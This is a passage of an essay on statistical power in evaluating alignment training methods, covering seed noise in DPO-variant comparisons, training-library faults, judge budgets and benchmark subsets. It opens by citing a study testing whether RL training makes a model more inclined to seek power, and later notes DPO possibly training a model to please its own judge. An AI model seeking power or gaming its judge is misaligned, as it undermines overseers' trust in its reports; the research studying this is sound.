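*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) has a suitable design but a different purpose. It tests 16 released checkpoints of one 7B model, OLMo-3, from supervised fine-tuning through DPO to reinforcement learning, to see whether training makes the model more inclined to seek means that serve almost any goal, such as power. Every checkpoint answers the same 76 tasks, and GPT-4o scores the answers, with a second judge as a check. Its subject is close to alignment, but 76 tasks with one answer each can reliably detect only changes of about 16 percentage points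 or more when the measured rate is near 50%.

Nobody seems to have tested released models repeatedly to see whether their published gains hold up, and judge fees don't explain why. Ten AlpacaEval passes for each of ten released checkpoints would cost at most $1,000 at the test's original price, or $200 with GPT-6.2 Sol as judge. The original judge has been retired, so researchers could not reproduce the published win rates, but they could still measure the gains again with a new judge.

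## Retraining: what several seeds show about claimed gains

Researchers have to retrain models with both methods on new seeds to learn whether one training method beats another, because a single run of each only compares two checkpoints. The clearest examples of such retraining come from mathematics and questions about images, which are scored with an answer key instead of a judge, so their seed noise may differ from that of judged conversation.

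### Twenty versions of DPO

Li trained plain DPO and 19 variants with five seeds each. Every run started from the same 1.5B chat model, Qwen 2.5 Instruct, and used preference pairs that this model had generated on GSM8K's 7,473 training problems. Li then tested the trained models on 1,319 other GSM8K problems. The models always gave their most probable answer, so a method's five scores should differ only because of training. Li compared each variant's average score with DPO's and required a p-value below 0.0026, to allow for 19 comparisons. The table shows DPO and the variants with the three highest and three lowest averages.

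| Method | Average of five seeds | Standard deviation between seeds | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | 0.6 | +4.1 points | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | 1.8 | +3.9 points | 0.019 |
| SPPO | 52.6% | 1.5 | +2.8 points | 0.052 |
| DPO | 49.8% | 2.3 | – | – |
| BetaDPO | 45.8% | 4.3 | −4.0 points | 0.11 |
| AlphaPO | 41.7% | 5.1 | −8.1 points | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | 2.1 | −11.5 points | below 0.0001 |

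No variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that "the upside is noise, the downside is real", and advises practitioners to use plain DPO. The AlphaPO row is a reason for caution, because its average was 8 points below DPO's and the difference was still not significant.

### What five seeds can detect

According to Li, the design has 80% power to detect effects of at least 1 point, or 0.8 standard deviations. The correct power for an effect of 0.8 standard deviations is about 2%. The test divides the observed difference by its standard error. With five runs per method, a true difference of 0.8 standard deviations gives a ratio of about 0.8 × √(5/2), or 1.3. The corrected threshold of p < 0.0026 requires a ratio of about 4.3, partly because five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Even at the ordinary 5% threshold,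 power would be only about 20%. Reaching 80% power at the corrected threshold would take nearly 50 seeds per method.

A gain of 1 point is even harder to detect. It equals 0.8 standard deviations only if the standard deviation is 1.25 points. DPO's standard deviation was 2.27 points, which puts the power below 1%.

The same calculation gives the smallest gain the study could reliably detect. For 80% power, the ratio has to be about 5.4, which corresponds to a gain of 3.4 standard deviations, or just under 8 points. If ORPO's true advantage were the 4.1 points observed, a repeat of the study would find it significant only about one time in five. The 95% interval for ORPO's gain runs from about 1 to 7 points before correcting for multiple comparisons and from roughly −2 to 10 afterward.

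So the study did not prove any variant better, but it did not show that the variants are equal either, and the results suggest that they aren't. If the 18 methods other than SimPO and AlphaPO, the two lowest, were equally good, the spread between seeds would give their averages a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. The actual figure is 2.4, and chance would produce a spread that large far less than once in a thousand studies. Some of these methods almost certainly do better than others on this task with these settings, but five seeds can't show which beat DPO. Li's estimate that the choice of loss function (the formula that training minimizes) makes a difference of about 1 point looks too low.

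More seeds would have been affordable. Detecting a 2-point gain at the corrected threshold would take about 40 seeds per method, or 800 runs in total. Li's models each took about 0.3 processor-hours to train and a little less to test, so 800 runs would take about 450 processor-hours and cost about $1,350. A test of conversation would also incur judge fees.

### SimPO, from last place to first

Li also compared a smaller group of methods at four model sizes. Among the five methods that need no new answers during training, SimPO scored lowest at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and highest at 7 billion. If rankings reverse like this, results from a small model are weak evidence about a larger one, and training small models is no longer a useful way to run many seeds with limited compute.

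The evidence for the reversal is weaker than it looks. SimPO's 2.0-point lead over DPO at 7B was about two standard errors by the rule of thumb for paired comparisons, and it comes from effectively one training run per method. Like the gains Lyu re-examined, the lead also depends on whether the scoring program accepts only answers in the expected format (the strict reading) or also finds answers written in other ways (the flexible reading).

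| Method at 7B | Strict reading | Flexible reading |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8% | 81.0% |
| DPO | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 76.4% | 80.3% |

With the flexible reading, SimPO falls from first to fourth and trails DPO by 4 points. Its lead over supervised fine-tuning shrinks from 9 points to less than 1. Li says that format explains part of the reversal, and format matters even more at 3B. The untrained 3B model scored 10.7% with the strict reading and 62.9% with the flexible one. Training with DPO raised the strict score to 16.5% but lowered the flexible score to 42.9%.

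SimPO's poor results on small models may be partly due to its settings. Li used a β of 0.1 for both DPO and SimPO. DPO multiplies β by a quantity summed over the whole answer, but SimPO multiplies it by an average per token, which is much smaller for a long answer. The same β therefore gives SimPO a far weaker training signal, and SimPO's developers used values of 2 or more. This can't be the whole explanation, since the same settings gave the top strict score at 7B. But the only significant result among the 19 comparisons is weaker evidence because it may depend on a single untuned setting.

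The differences on GSM8K did not carry over to harder mathematics. Five methods that were up to 19 points apart on GSM8K at 1.5B parameters all scored between 26.5% and 27.0% on MATH, a 5,000-problem test where the standard error of a single score is about 0.6 points. The study is good evidence that small gains from new DPO variants need many seeds to confirm. But it used one model family, one training task and preferences that did not come from humans, so it is poor evidence about which variant best aligns a chat model.

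### A seed that changed nothing

The software fault in Li's first runs shows how repeated training can give false confidence. PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which shuffles the training examples, uses a seed of 0 unless the user's program sets another. Li's program did not, so every run used the examples in the same order, and nothing else in the training was random. Three DPO runs at 1.5B with different seeds all scored exactly 51.18%, with a reported standard deviation of zero.

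After the repair, the three seeds scored 49.58%, 49.43% and 48.22%, so the original score was 2.1 points above the new average. For SimPO, the original 43.4% was 4.8 points above the new average and higher than any of the three new runs. Readers of a table with "±0.0" would have thought these original scores were perfectly stable, when they came from one order of the data that happened to work well.

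Even the repaired figures slightly understate the variation. For most methods, Li divided the squared deviations by the number of runs instead of by one less, which matters when there are only three. The usual formula gives DPO a standard deviation of 0.75 points instead of 0.61, and KTO 2.2 instead of 1.8. At 3B, Li reports a standard deviation of 2.01 points for DPO and suggests that training becomes less stable as models grow. That figure comes from two runs, which scored 16.45% and 12.43%. Two runs are too few to support the claim, and the first may be the old run, since its score is identical to the one from before the repair.

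The main comparison also contains an inconsistency. Li writes that 12 of the 20 DPO versions had byte-identical final losses across all five seeds. Identical runs should produce identical models, which should get identical scores if they always give their most probable answer. Yet the results table reports a nonzero spread for all 20 versions. The table probably comes from runs with working seeds, because SimPO's average there is 38.2%, close to the 38.7% from the repaired runs and far from the original 43.4%. The remark about identical losses may be left over from an earlier draft.

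The paper doesn't settle this, and every p-value in the comparison depends on those spreads. The five methods that Li retrained after the repair had a pooled standard deviation of 1.5 points. If DPO's true standard deviation were the same, the smallest detectable gain would be about 5 points instead of 8, and the study still could not have reliably confirmed a gain as large as ORPO's.

### More settings or more seeds

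The most obvious objection to a comparison like Li's is that it uses default settings, so a method may do badly only for lack of tuning. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 algorithms for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the family of methods from which DPO descends, across different tasks, rewards and training settings. It used 3,500 runs, about 200 per algorithm. *Back-to-Basics Revisited* had earlier combined sixteen such algorithms with extensive searches over settings. Li notes that Spangher and colleagues used a single model size, so they could not have found a reversal between small and large models.

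Runs with different settings can't simply replace runs with different seeds. A search over settings gives each method a fair chance, but choosing the best of many inflates the method's score. With 20 equally good settings, one seed each and the 2.27-point standard deviation of Li's DPO runs, the best setting would appear about 4.2 points better than the average one. If the new method gets 20 tries and the baseline gets one, the new method gains those 4 points without being any better. Searching equally for both methods removes most of this advantage, and retraining each winning setting with fresh seeds removes the rest.

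### Gains larger than seed noise

Some reported gains do hold up when researchers retrain the model. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning*, propose a reinforcement-learning method for models that answer questions about images. During training, the method compares where the model looks in the image when its answers are correct and when they aren't, and uses the difference to choose which parts of an answer to reinforce. They trained a 9B model with this method and with DAPO, an established alternative, using three seeds for each, and averaged the scores over 14 benchmarks.

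| Method | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 84.64% | 84.18% | 84.79% | 84.54% |
| New method | 87.88% | 87.88% | 87.29% | 87.68% |
| Gain | 3.24 points | 3.70 points | 2.50 points | 3.15 points |

The worst run of the new method beat the best run of DAPO by 2.5 points. The average gain has a 95% interval of 1.64 to 4.65 points and a p-value of 0.012. Three seeds were enough here because the gain was about nine times the standard deviation between seeds.

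Xiao and colleagues paired the two runs that had the same seed number. Unlike pairing by prompt, pairing by seed cancels little noise, because runs that share a seed but use different training methods soon generate different answers and diverge. Here the paired gains varied slightly more than they would have if the runs had been unrelated. An ordinary unpaired test gives a narrower interval, from 2.4 to 3.9 points, because it estimates the noise from six runs instead of three differences.

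Both intervals reflect only variation between seeds on a fixed set of benchmarks. In the published comparison for the first seed, the new method beat DAPO on all 14 benchmarks, by between 1.3 and 9.1 points, so the gain doesn't come from one lucky result. The results for two other models are less certain because they rest on one seed, and some of the competing scores come from other teams' released models, which ran with different answer lengths and levels of randomness.

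Each run took nearly 90 hours on eight processors, so the two extra seeds for each method used roughly 2,800 processor-hours, or $8,400 at $3 per processor-hour. That is several times what 800 runs would have cost Li, so price alone doesn't determine how many seeds researchers run.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) found a stable gain from DPO itself. The paper's model takes one internal state of a language model, a long list of numbers, and generates an approximation of the text that produced it. Another language model then answers questions from this reconstruction, and a judge grades the answers. Across five seeds, DPO improved on supervised fine-tuning by 8.9 points on questions about the gist and 7.0 points on questions about details. Both gains had a standard deviation of about 1 point between seeds, so the 95% interval for the gist gain is about 7.7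 to 10.1 points.

Seed noise can't explain a gain like that, but judge bias might explain part of it. The same judge, Qwen3-32B, picked the preference pairs for training and graded the final test, so DPO could have trained the model to produce whatever that judge scores highly. The overlap in names and numbers between the original and the reconstruction, which is measured without a judge, fell very slightly, from 0.232 to 0.228. The share of heavily repetitive outputs rose from 0.8% to 4.6%.

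A different judge confirmed some of the improvement. In a separate experiment with harmful requests, GPT-4.1-mini scored how well the reconstruction preserved what the user wanted, and the score rose from 0.64 to 0.77 after four rounds of DPO. On clinical notes, however, the share of patients whose sex the model got right fell from 96% to 70%. Zhao and colleagues have shown a reproducible change in the model, but it is an improvement only for some purposes.

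Their comparison is also easier than the one in most alignment papers, because they measured what DPO adds to a model that has had no preference optimization. A new variant has to beat a model that DPO has already improved, so its gain is usually much smaller, but the seed noise is about the same.

### How many seeds a claim needs

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) is a practitioner's record of many training runs on one or a few processors, including the failures. It covers mathematics and information-seeking agents, not alignment. Verma measured a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds. With that much variation, detecting a 5-point gain with 80% power and no correction for multiple comparisons takes 16 seeds per method. A 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes about 99.

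Reducing the noise can eliminate many of these runs, because the number of seeds needed grows with the square of the standard deviation. One comparison needed 56 seeds when the model's weights had the usual 16-bit precision, but only about seven with 4-bit weights, because the standard deviation was about a third as large. However, a team that switches formats to use fewer seeds may be studying a different question from the one it started with. Verma had also claimed, from a single seed, that the 4-bit format did not reduce quality, but later withdrew that claim.

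Verma argues that most small gains reported in reinforcement learning would fail this calculation, since papers usually use one to three seeds. That holds where seed noise is as large as Verma's, but other studies measured much less. The last column of the next table gives the number of seeds per method that a single comparison needs to detect a 2-point gain, again with 80% power at the 5% level. The first row comes from *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026), a retraining study of mathematics models.

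| Study | What the score measures | Standard deviation between seeds | Seeds to detect 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limozin and colleagues | Six tests, supervised fine-tuning, 7B | 0.2 points | 2 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 14 image benchmarks, 9B | 0.3 points | 2 |
| Li, three repaired runs | GSM8K, DPO, 1.5B | 0.75 points | 4 |
| Li, five runs | GSM8K, DPO, 1.5B | 2.3 points | 21 |
| Verma | Verma's own reinforcement-learning runs | about 5 points | 99 |

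The two middle rows describe the same method, model size and test. Estimates from three and five runs are so imprecise that a threefold difference between them is not surprising. A team that plans its study from a few pilot runs could easily use far too few seeds.

Averages over many benchmarks vary least, probably because a seed that helps on one test often hurts on another. Scores also vary more on smaller tests, because two equally good checkpoints still solve partly different problems. On 1,319 problems, this alone would make scores near 50% vary by about 1 point between seeds. It could explain all of the 0.75 points in Li's repaired runs, and a larger test would reduce it. It could not explain most of the 2.3 points, and only more training runs would average out the rest.

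None of these figures comes from a standard judged conversation benchmark such as AlpacaEval, so an alignment team has to measure its own seed noise to work out how many seeds it needs.

Verma also records a costly mistake made when choosing between checkpoints of a search agent on about 36 questions per dataset. One checkpoint scored 66.7% on trivia questions and 41.7% on questions people typed into a search engine. With 500 questions per dataset, its scores fell to 55.6% and 35.0%, and the ranking of the checkpoints changed. A score near 50% on 36 questions has a 95% interval of about 16 points on either side, and choosing the checkpoint with the highest score makes an overestimate likely.

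Even with 500 questions per dataset, two evaluations of the agent's best version averaged 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma lists several possible causes, such as a different description of the search tool or a different program for reading answers, but had not found the actual cause. The version came first in both evaluations, so Verma keeps the ranking but makes no claim about the absolute score.

Checking old claims against the seed calculation led to the withdrawal of the claim about the 4-bit format, but one other finding survived and another became stronger. In the stronger one, a 14B model seemed to gain 16.7 points from training when it always gave its most probable answer. When it reasoned at length before answering, it scored 23.6 points below its starting point, averaged over four seeds. The extra seeds made this drop convincing, but Verma would not have seen it without also changing how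 the model was tested.

### A baseline that more seeds could not fix

Retraining can also expose errors that affect every seed equally. Several recent papers propose mixing supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in one stage, and report better mathematics scores than the standard method of doing one after the other. Limozin and colleagues found that many of these papers had compared their methods with a faulty version of supervised fine-tuning.

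The more serious fault was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models. When a batch of examples doesn't fit in memory, the software splits it into smaller parts, adds up the changes computed from each part, and then updates the model once. In one memory-saving mode, DeepSpeed used only the changes from the first part. Training continued without crashing, but most of each batch had no effect on the model.

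A second fault was in how some training programs averaged errors over tokens. They averaged within each part of a batch and then averaged the results without weighting them by length. If one part has 100 tokens and another has 1,000, each token in the short part counts ten times as much.

Limozin and colleagues fixed the faults separately and together, training a 7B model with three seeds each time. The scores are averages over six tests, five of them in mathematics.

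| Version of supervised fine-tuning | Average score ± standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Both faults present | 48.3 ± 0.8 |
| Averaging fixed | 49.1 ± 0.9 |
| DeepSpeed fixed | 53.4 ± 0.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 ± 0.2 |
| Separate program without either fault | 53.8 ± 0.1 |

The faults lowered the baseline score by 5.7 points, about seven times the faulty baseline's standard deviation, and running more seeds would not have revealed them. Comparison with an independently written program confirmed that something was wrong. The mixed methods had run in that other program, so the DeepSpeed fault lowered only the baseline.

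Once repaired, the standard sequence averaged 57.0 on six mathematics tests, with a standard deviation of 0.3 over three seeds, compared with 53.2 for the best published mixed method. The supervised baseline for that method had been trained with a sound program, but at a tenth of the learning rate other teams used. When Limozin and colleagues reproduced that baseline, it scored 48.3 on the earlier set of six tests, compared with 53.8 at the usual settings. The better baseline cut the mixed method's advantage over supervised fine-tuning alone from 7.6 points to 2.1.

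The study retrained only two of the five mixed methods, with one seed each because of the cost, and one of them scored 3.8 points below its published result. But the repaired sequence also beats the published scores, so the mathematics result doesn't depend on those two runs. On three tests outside mathematics, one mixed method still led by 2.6 points. Nobody has tested whether a mixed stage would help after properly working supervised fine-tuning.

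The same faults could affect alignment research, because the DeepSpeed error dates from September 2024 and reached TRL, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory, three widely used training programs. Li's DPO comparison should be unaffected because it used a different DeepSpeed mode. If a paper trained both DPO and its new variant in an affected program, the error would handicap both methods. That is fairer than handicapping one, but the paper's ranking would apply to models that had learned from only part of their data. DeepSpeed has since adopted the correction, but only retraining with the repaired software can show which gains in older papers depended on the fault.

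## Tests of cheaper designs: getting more power from the same budget

An alignment team can spend its next dollar on another training run or on more judged prompts. The better choice depends on the price of each and how much noise it removes. Other proposals save money by judging some answers more than others, testing on fewer prompts or reusing earlier results. Most were designed for scoring answers or ranking very different models, so the savings don't always carry over to comparisons between two versions of one recipe.

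### Training seeds or judged prompts

Suppose a team trains one recipe with R seeds and judges each checkpoint on n fresh prompts. Let s² be the variance between seeds and e² the variance of a single judged result. A training run costs T and a judgment costs J. Then

variance of the recipe's average score = (s² + e²/n) / R

cost = R × (T + n × J)

Multiplying the two expressions removes R:

variance × cost = s²T + e²J + s²J × n + e²T / n

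The first two terms don't depend on n. The third grows with n and the fourth shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

best n = √((T/J) × (e²/s²))

The total budget does not appear in this formula, so a team that receives more money should train more seeds and keep the number of prompts per run the same.

For a small model, a training run might cost T = $3 and judging one prompt J = $0.0125. If the standard deviation across seeds is 2 points (s = 0.02) and the win rate is near 50%, so that e² = 0.25, the best n is √(240 × 625), or about 390 prompts per run. The team then spends $4.84 on judging for every $3 of training. If a training run costs $300 instead, the best n rises to about 3,900, but judging is only 14% of the total cost.

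For the model that costs $3 to train, using half or twice the optimal number of prompts per run raises the standard error by only about 6%, so a rough estimate of the seed noise is enough to choose that number. Training only one seed raises the standard error much more. With $500, one run judged on nearly 40,000 prompts has a standard error of 2.0 points, compared with 0.4 points for 63 runs judged on 387 prompts each.

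Comparing two recipes doubles the seed variance to 2s², while pairing by prompt keeps the variance per prompt near 0.25 if Wang's rule holds. The best number of prompts per run, n, therefore falls by a factor of √2, from about 390 to 270.

### When every run uses the same prompts

The formula assumes fresh prompts for each seed, but most teams test every checkpoint on one fixed set. For a paired comparison with R seeds per recipe, the variance is then

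variance of the measured gain = 2s²/R + 2a²/(n × R) + d²/n

Here a² is the variance from answer noise and random judge error, and d² measures how much the true gain differs from prompt to prompt. Extra seeds reduce the noise from answers and the judge, but they can't bring the total variance below the part due to differences between prompts.

On HumanEval, prompt noise makes up a sixteenth to a quarter of the variance of a paired difference. If its share is the same in judged conversation, the standard error on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts would still be 0.4 to 0.9 points no matter how many seeds were run. The smallest detectable gain would then be about 1.2 to 2.5 points at best.

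Repeated runs on a fixed test set can therefore make results look more precise than they are. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), which tests models that interpret images and video, reports that three runs of one model varied by less than half a point on each of five tasks. It warns against using this spread to compare models, because the spread leaves out the largest source of uncertainty, the choice of test items. Those runs differed only in how the model generated its answers, but the warning also applies to runs that differ in training seed.

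A team with a large pool of prompts can lower the floor without collecting more judgments. Suppose it has 4,500 prompts and ten seeds per recipe. It can match each DPO checkpoint with one checkpoint of the variant and test each pair on a separate set of 450 prompts. This preserves the pairing and lowers the floor to d²/4,500, with a tenth of the judgments needed to test every checkpoint on every prompt. The only drawback is that answer noise and judge error are averaged over fewer judgments than in the full design.

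### Judging some answers more than others

An LLM judge's scores can vary more across repeated attempts for some answers than for others. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) presents a method that next judges the answer with the highest ratio of score variance to judgments so far, so the number of judgments each answer receives ends up proportional to its variance. Because the variances are unknown in advance, the method first judges every answer equally often (about 20 times in the main experiment) and then uses deliberately high estimates of the variances.

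The test used 30 scores for each of 1,000 answers from HelpSteer2, a dataset that also has human ratings. Two small judge models produced the scores, rating four qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. A simulation then drew from these scores. The measure of success was the largest error on any single answer.

Saha and colleagues conclude that their adaptive method halves the number of judgments needed, but their results support this in only four of the eight combinations of judge and quality. In one of those four, with GPT-4.1 nano judging helpfulness, the largest error was 0.27 with 50,000 adaptive judgments and 0.29 with 100,000 evenly spread ones. In the other four combinations, the adaptive method with half as many judgments had an error 6% to 22% higher than even spreading.

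This saving disappears when the goal is to estimate an average score, such as a win rate. Suppose a judge's scores have a variance of 1 for one answer and 9 for another, and the budget covers 20 judgments.

| Split of 20 judgments | Judgments per answer | Variance of the average score |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 10 and 10 | 0.25 |
| Proportional to variance | 2 and 18 | 0.25 |
| Proportional to standard deviation | 5 and 15 | 0.20 |

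The first two splits always estimate the average equally precisely, whatever the variances. A team that wants an average would therefore do better to allocate judgments in proportion to the standard deviation, though it would usually gain more by judging new prompts once each. Saha and colleagues' method is better suited to tasks where each answer's score matters, such as choosing preference pairs for training.

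Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, add a choice between judges. They prove that the best judge for each answer is the one with the lowest product of price and variance. If one judge costs 1 cent with a variance of 1, and another costs 0.2 cents with a variance of 3, the products are 1 and 0.6, so the cheaper judge is the better choice even though each of its scores is less reliable. One version of the method minimizes the total squared error over all answers by dividing the budget among them in proportion to the square root of each answer's lowest product. This is also the best split for estimating an average.

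The paper tests the method on simulated data and on repeated HelpSteer2 scores from three judges. In both tests, the method had lower error than an even split and came close to the result with known variances as the budget grew. The paper presents these results as error curves, so they don't give a single percentage saved. The HelpSteer2 test gave all three judges the same price, so only the simulated data tested the trade-off between price and reliability.

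Lee and colleagues assume unbiased judges, which is the bigger problem for alignment. A judge that gave every answer 3 out of 5 would have no variance, so it would look like an excellent use of the budget. On HelpSteer2, the error stopped falling before it reached zero, and they suggest that this may be because the judges' average scores differ.

### Mixing cheap and expensive raters

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, do allow for a biased judge. They use prediction-powered inference, with any cheap rater in the judge's role and any expensive one in place of people. Their contribution is a rule for the share of answers that the expensive rater should score:

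share = √((cheap price / expensive price) × M / (V − M))

V is the variance of the expensive rater's scores, and M is the average squared difference between the two raters' scores. If M is nearly as large as V, the cheap rater is useless and the team should pay only for the expensive one. The square root comes from the same kind of trade-off as the one between seeds and prompts.

For example, suppose the cheap rater costs a hundredth as much as the expensive one and disagrees with it on 10% of yes/no verdicts, and that V is 0.25. The expensive rater should then score about 8% of the answers. This gives the same precision as using the expensive rater alone, for about half the money.

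A second version sends an answer to the expensive rater more often when the cheap rater is likely to be wrong. The test estimated how often GPT-4 beats Claude 2.1 on prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. The expensive rater was the majority of ten Gemini 1.5 Flash verdicts, and the cheap one was a small Gemma model trained to predict them. To reach a typical error of 5 points, the method needed about 40% of the budget that the expensive rater alone would have needed, or about 50% on a subset with only the easiest and hardest prompts.

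These savings depended on using data from other pairs of models to choose the rule's settings. The advantage was smaller when Angelopoulos and colleagues instead learned the settings from the expensive rater's scores on the first 200 answers. Both raters in the Chatbot Arena test were also language models, so the result doesn't show how much a model could save by standing in for people. A separate test used human labels of whether answers were correct and supported by a source. It showed an improvement too, but the Chatbot Arena figures can't be applied to it.

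Even with a 60% saving, detecting a 2-point gain between two methods would still cost nearly $1,200, compared with about $2,900 using human verdicts alone.

### Testing on fewer prompts

The largest claimed savings come from using fewer test questions. *tinyBenchmarks* (Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) replaced the roughly 14,000 questions of MMLU with 100 and estimated a model's score on the full set with an average error of about 2 points.

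tinyBenchmarks started with the question-by-question results of 395 language models. It used results from about three quarters of them to fit a statistical model from educational testing, item response theory, which estimates how difficult each question is and which abilities it requires. It then grouped similar questions, chose one from each group, and weighted it by the size of its group. The most accurate version also predicts a language model's answers to the questions left out. The same approach cut AlpacaEval 2 from 805 prompts to 100, with an average error of about 2 points. At the original price, that saves less than $9 per checkpoint.

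Savings are larger on HELM, a broad collection of language-model tests where evaluating one model could cost over $10,000 in 2022. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, researchers could cut its computation by a factor of 100 to 200 and keep nearly the same ranking of models. For agent tests, keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts had solved cuts computation by a factor of just 2 to 3.5. Each agent task is a long run with its own randomness, so one task is a poor substitute for many others.

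A subset of prompts can rank very different models much more reliably than it can compare two checkpoints. With 100 randomly chosen prompts and scores near 50%, Wang's rule gives a standard error of 5 points for a paired difference. Two models 20 points apart will then almost never swap places, but two checkpoints 2 points apart will swap about a third of the time. A leaderboard contains many widely separated pairs, so its overall ranking can look stable even if the subset is nearly useless for an ablation.

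Carefully selecting questions may not help much when comparing two similar models. The selection relies on patterns among earlier models, such as a question that strong models answer correctly and weak ones don't. Two DPO variants have almost the same abilities and may differ mainly in style or in a few borderline answers. If one selected question represents 140 others, a chance change in its answer also counts 140 times.

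In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) measured how far apart two models' scores must be for a subset to rank the models correctly at least 80% of the time. Among 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters, subsets of 25 MMLU-Pro questions required a gap of 5 points or more, and 51% of the pairs were closer than that. With 1,000 questions, most selection methods still required a gap of 2 points. Once a subset had about 250 questions, random selection did about as well as the specialized methods.

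This standard is also much easier to meet than 80% power. Guessing puts half of all pairs in the right order, and getting 80% of them right takes a true gap of only about 0.84 standard errors, whereas 80% power takes 2.8. A subset that Yauney and colleagues would call reliable for 2-point gaps might need a gap of 6 or 7 points to produce a significant result 80% of the time.

*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, by Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), is the closest thing to a direct test on one training recipe. They trained ten 7B models from scratch, varying only the seed for the starting weights, then compared the full tests with the 100-question versions from *tinyBenchmarks*. The last column gives the result with predictions for the missing questions.

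| Test | Questions in full test | Seed standard deviation, full test | 100 questions | 100 questions with predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 points | 2.06 points | 2.42 points |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.41 points | 1.16 points | 1.49 points |
| ARC-C | 1,165 | 0.80 points | 1.80 points | 1.86 points |

On HellaSwag, the spread grew almost tenfold. We would expect about the same increase from 100 random questions if the original spread came entirely from the test's limited number of questions, so careful selection seems to have added almost nothing. By the usual formula, detecting a 2-point gain would take two seeds per recipe with the full test and 17 with the 100 questions. For a $3 model scored by an answer key, the extra training would probably cost more than the shorter test saves.

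Madaan and colleagues studied pre-training, using tests scored against an answer key. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with DPO variants and an LLM judge. Until someone does, small subsets are best used for finding large differences, such as a setting that ruins the model.

### Reusing stored outputs

A team can also save money by reusing existing test results. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common file format and a public store for these results. By May 2026 the store held more than 200,000 results from 22,235 models. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating those runs would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

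Each record can include who ran the test, how they accessed the model, the settings and the score. An optional second file holds the prompt, answer and score for each test item. A paired comparison requires this second file.

Averaged over the store's 31 source formats, only 23% of records give the temperature and 30% give the sample size behind an uncertainty estimate. Missing details can matter a great deal. For example, published MMLU scores for one 65B Llama model include both 63.7 and 48.8 because the testers used different software.

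Even when two runs build a test by the same procedure, they may not use the same prompts. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 HELM tests and matched their results with the official records. On one test, the two versions used entirely different examples from the same dataset because a change in the data software had reordered the rows. Those results could not be paired, and the average scores alone would not have revealed the problem.

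For judged alignment tests, a paper should publish the exact prompts, every checkpoint's answers and the reference model's answers. It should also give the verdict for each prompt in each answer order, the judge's version and instructions, the generation settings, and the training seed behind each answer. The answers will stay useful after the provider retires the judge. Released checkpoints are even more useful because others can run them on new prompts.

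Batzner and colleagues say that the store only partly supports human preference judgments, which an alignment team would need to check its judge.

### A plan for $1,000

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new variant beats DPO on a 1.5B model. Training costs $3 per run, about what Li paid. Each judgment costs 1.25 cents, which is enough for GPT-6.2 Sol to compare a pair of responses in both orders if it writes about 375 tokens each time.

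The team first filters 4,500 good prompts from public conversations, as Li and colleagues did for Arena-Hard. The filtering uses an open-weight model and costs about $45. An open-weight model also writes the reference answers, because no provider can retire such a model. The team then spends $99 trying nine settings of each method on 200 separate development prompts, and $30 on 50 human labels for each method.

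That leaves $826 for the main comparison. The team trains each method with 64 new seeds, using its chosen settings. It then pairs the checkpoints and judges each pair on about 270 prompts, selected so that every prompt in the pool is used about equally often. This costs $816.

The next table gives the best design at each of three levels of seed noise. The levels come from Li's repaired runs, the example above, and Verma's reinforcement-learning runs. The gains assume win rates near 50%, Wang's rule, and the same range of prompt noise as before.

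| Seed standard deviation | Prompts per run | Seeds per method | Smallest detectable gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 points | 730 | 34 | 1.2–1.4 points |
| 2 points | 270 | 64 | 1.5–1.7 points |
| 5 points | 110 | 94 | 2.5–2.6 points |

If prompt noise made up all of the variance per prompt, the figure in the middle row would rise to about 2.3 points. The team can use the first few pairs as a pilot to measure seed noise and adjust the number of prompts. But it should fix its total spending in advance, because stopping as soon as the result becomes significant would produce more false positives. The analysis also has to account for prompts that several pairs share, because treating the 64 differences as independent would make the standard error slightly too small.

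One seed per method, judged on all 4,500 prompts, would cost about $120. But if the standard deviation across seeds were 2 points, the true standard error of the difference between methods would be 2.9 points, and the smallest detectable gain would be about 8 points.

Using AlpacaEval's 805 prompts for every run would also be less effective. The budget would cover 31 seeds per method, and the smallest detectable gain would be between 2 and 3 points.

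Ablations use up the budget quickly. If the team adds three ablations to the two main methods, it can afford 25 seeds for each of the five recipes. After a Bonferroni correction for four comparisons with DPO, it could detect gains of about 3 points. A half-point effect from a single ablation would still be far too small to detect.

Fifty human labels per method are too few to rule out that a 2-point gain comes from the judge's preference for longer answers. The plan is also limited to small models, because at $96 per run, four seeds per method would cost $768, and seed noise alone would keep the smallest detectable gain near 5 points.

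A published baseline would help in both cases. If an earlier paper had released the answers of 64 DPO checkpoints to the same prompts, the team with the small model would save $192 in training. If the verdicts were public too and the same judge were still available, the team would save $408 in total, half the cost of the main comparison.
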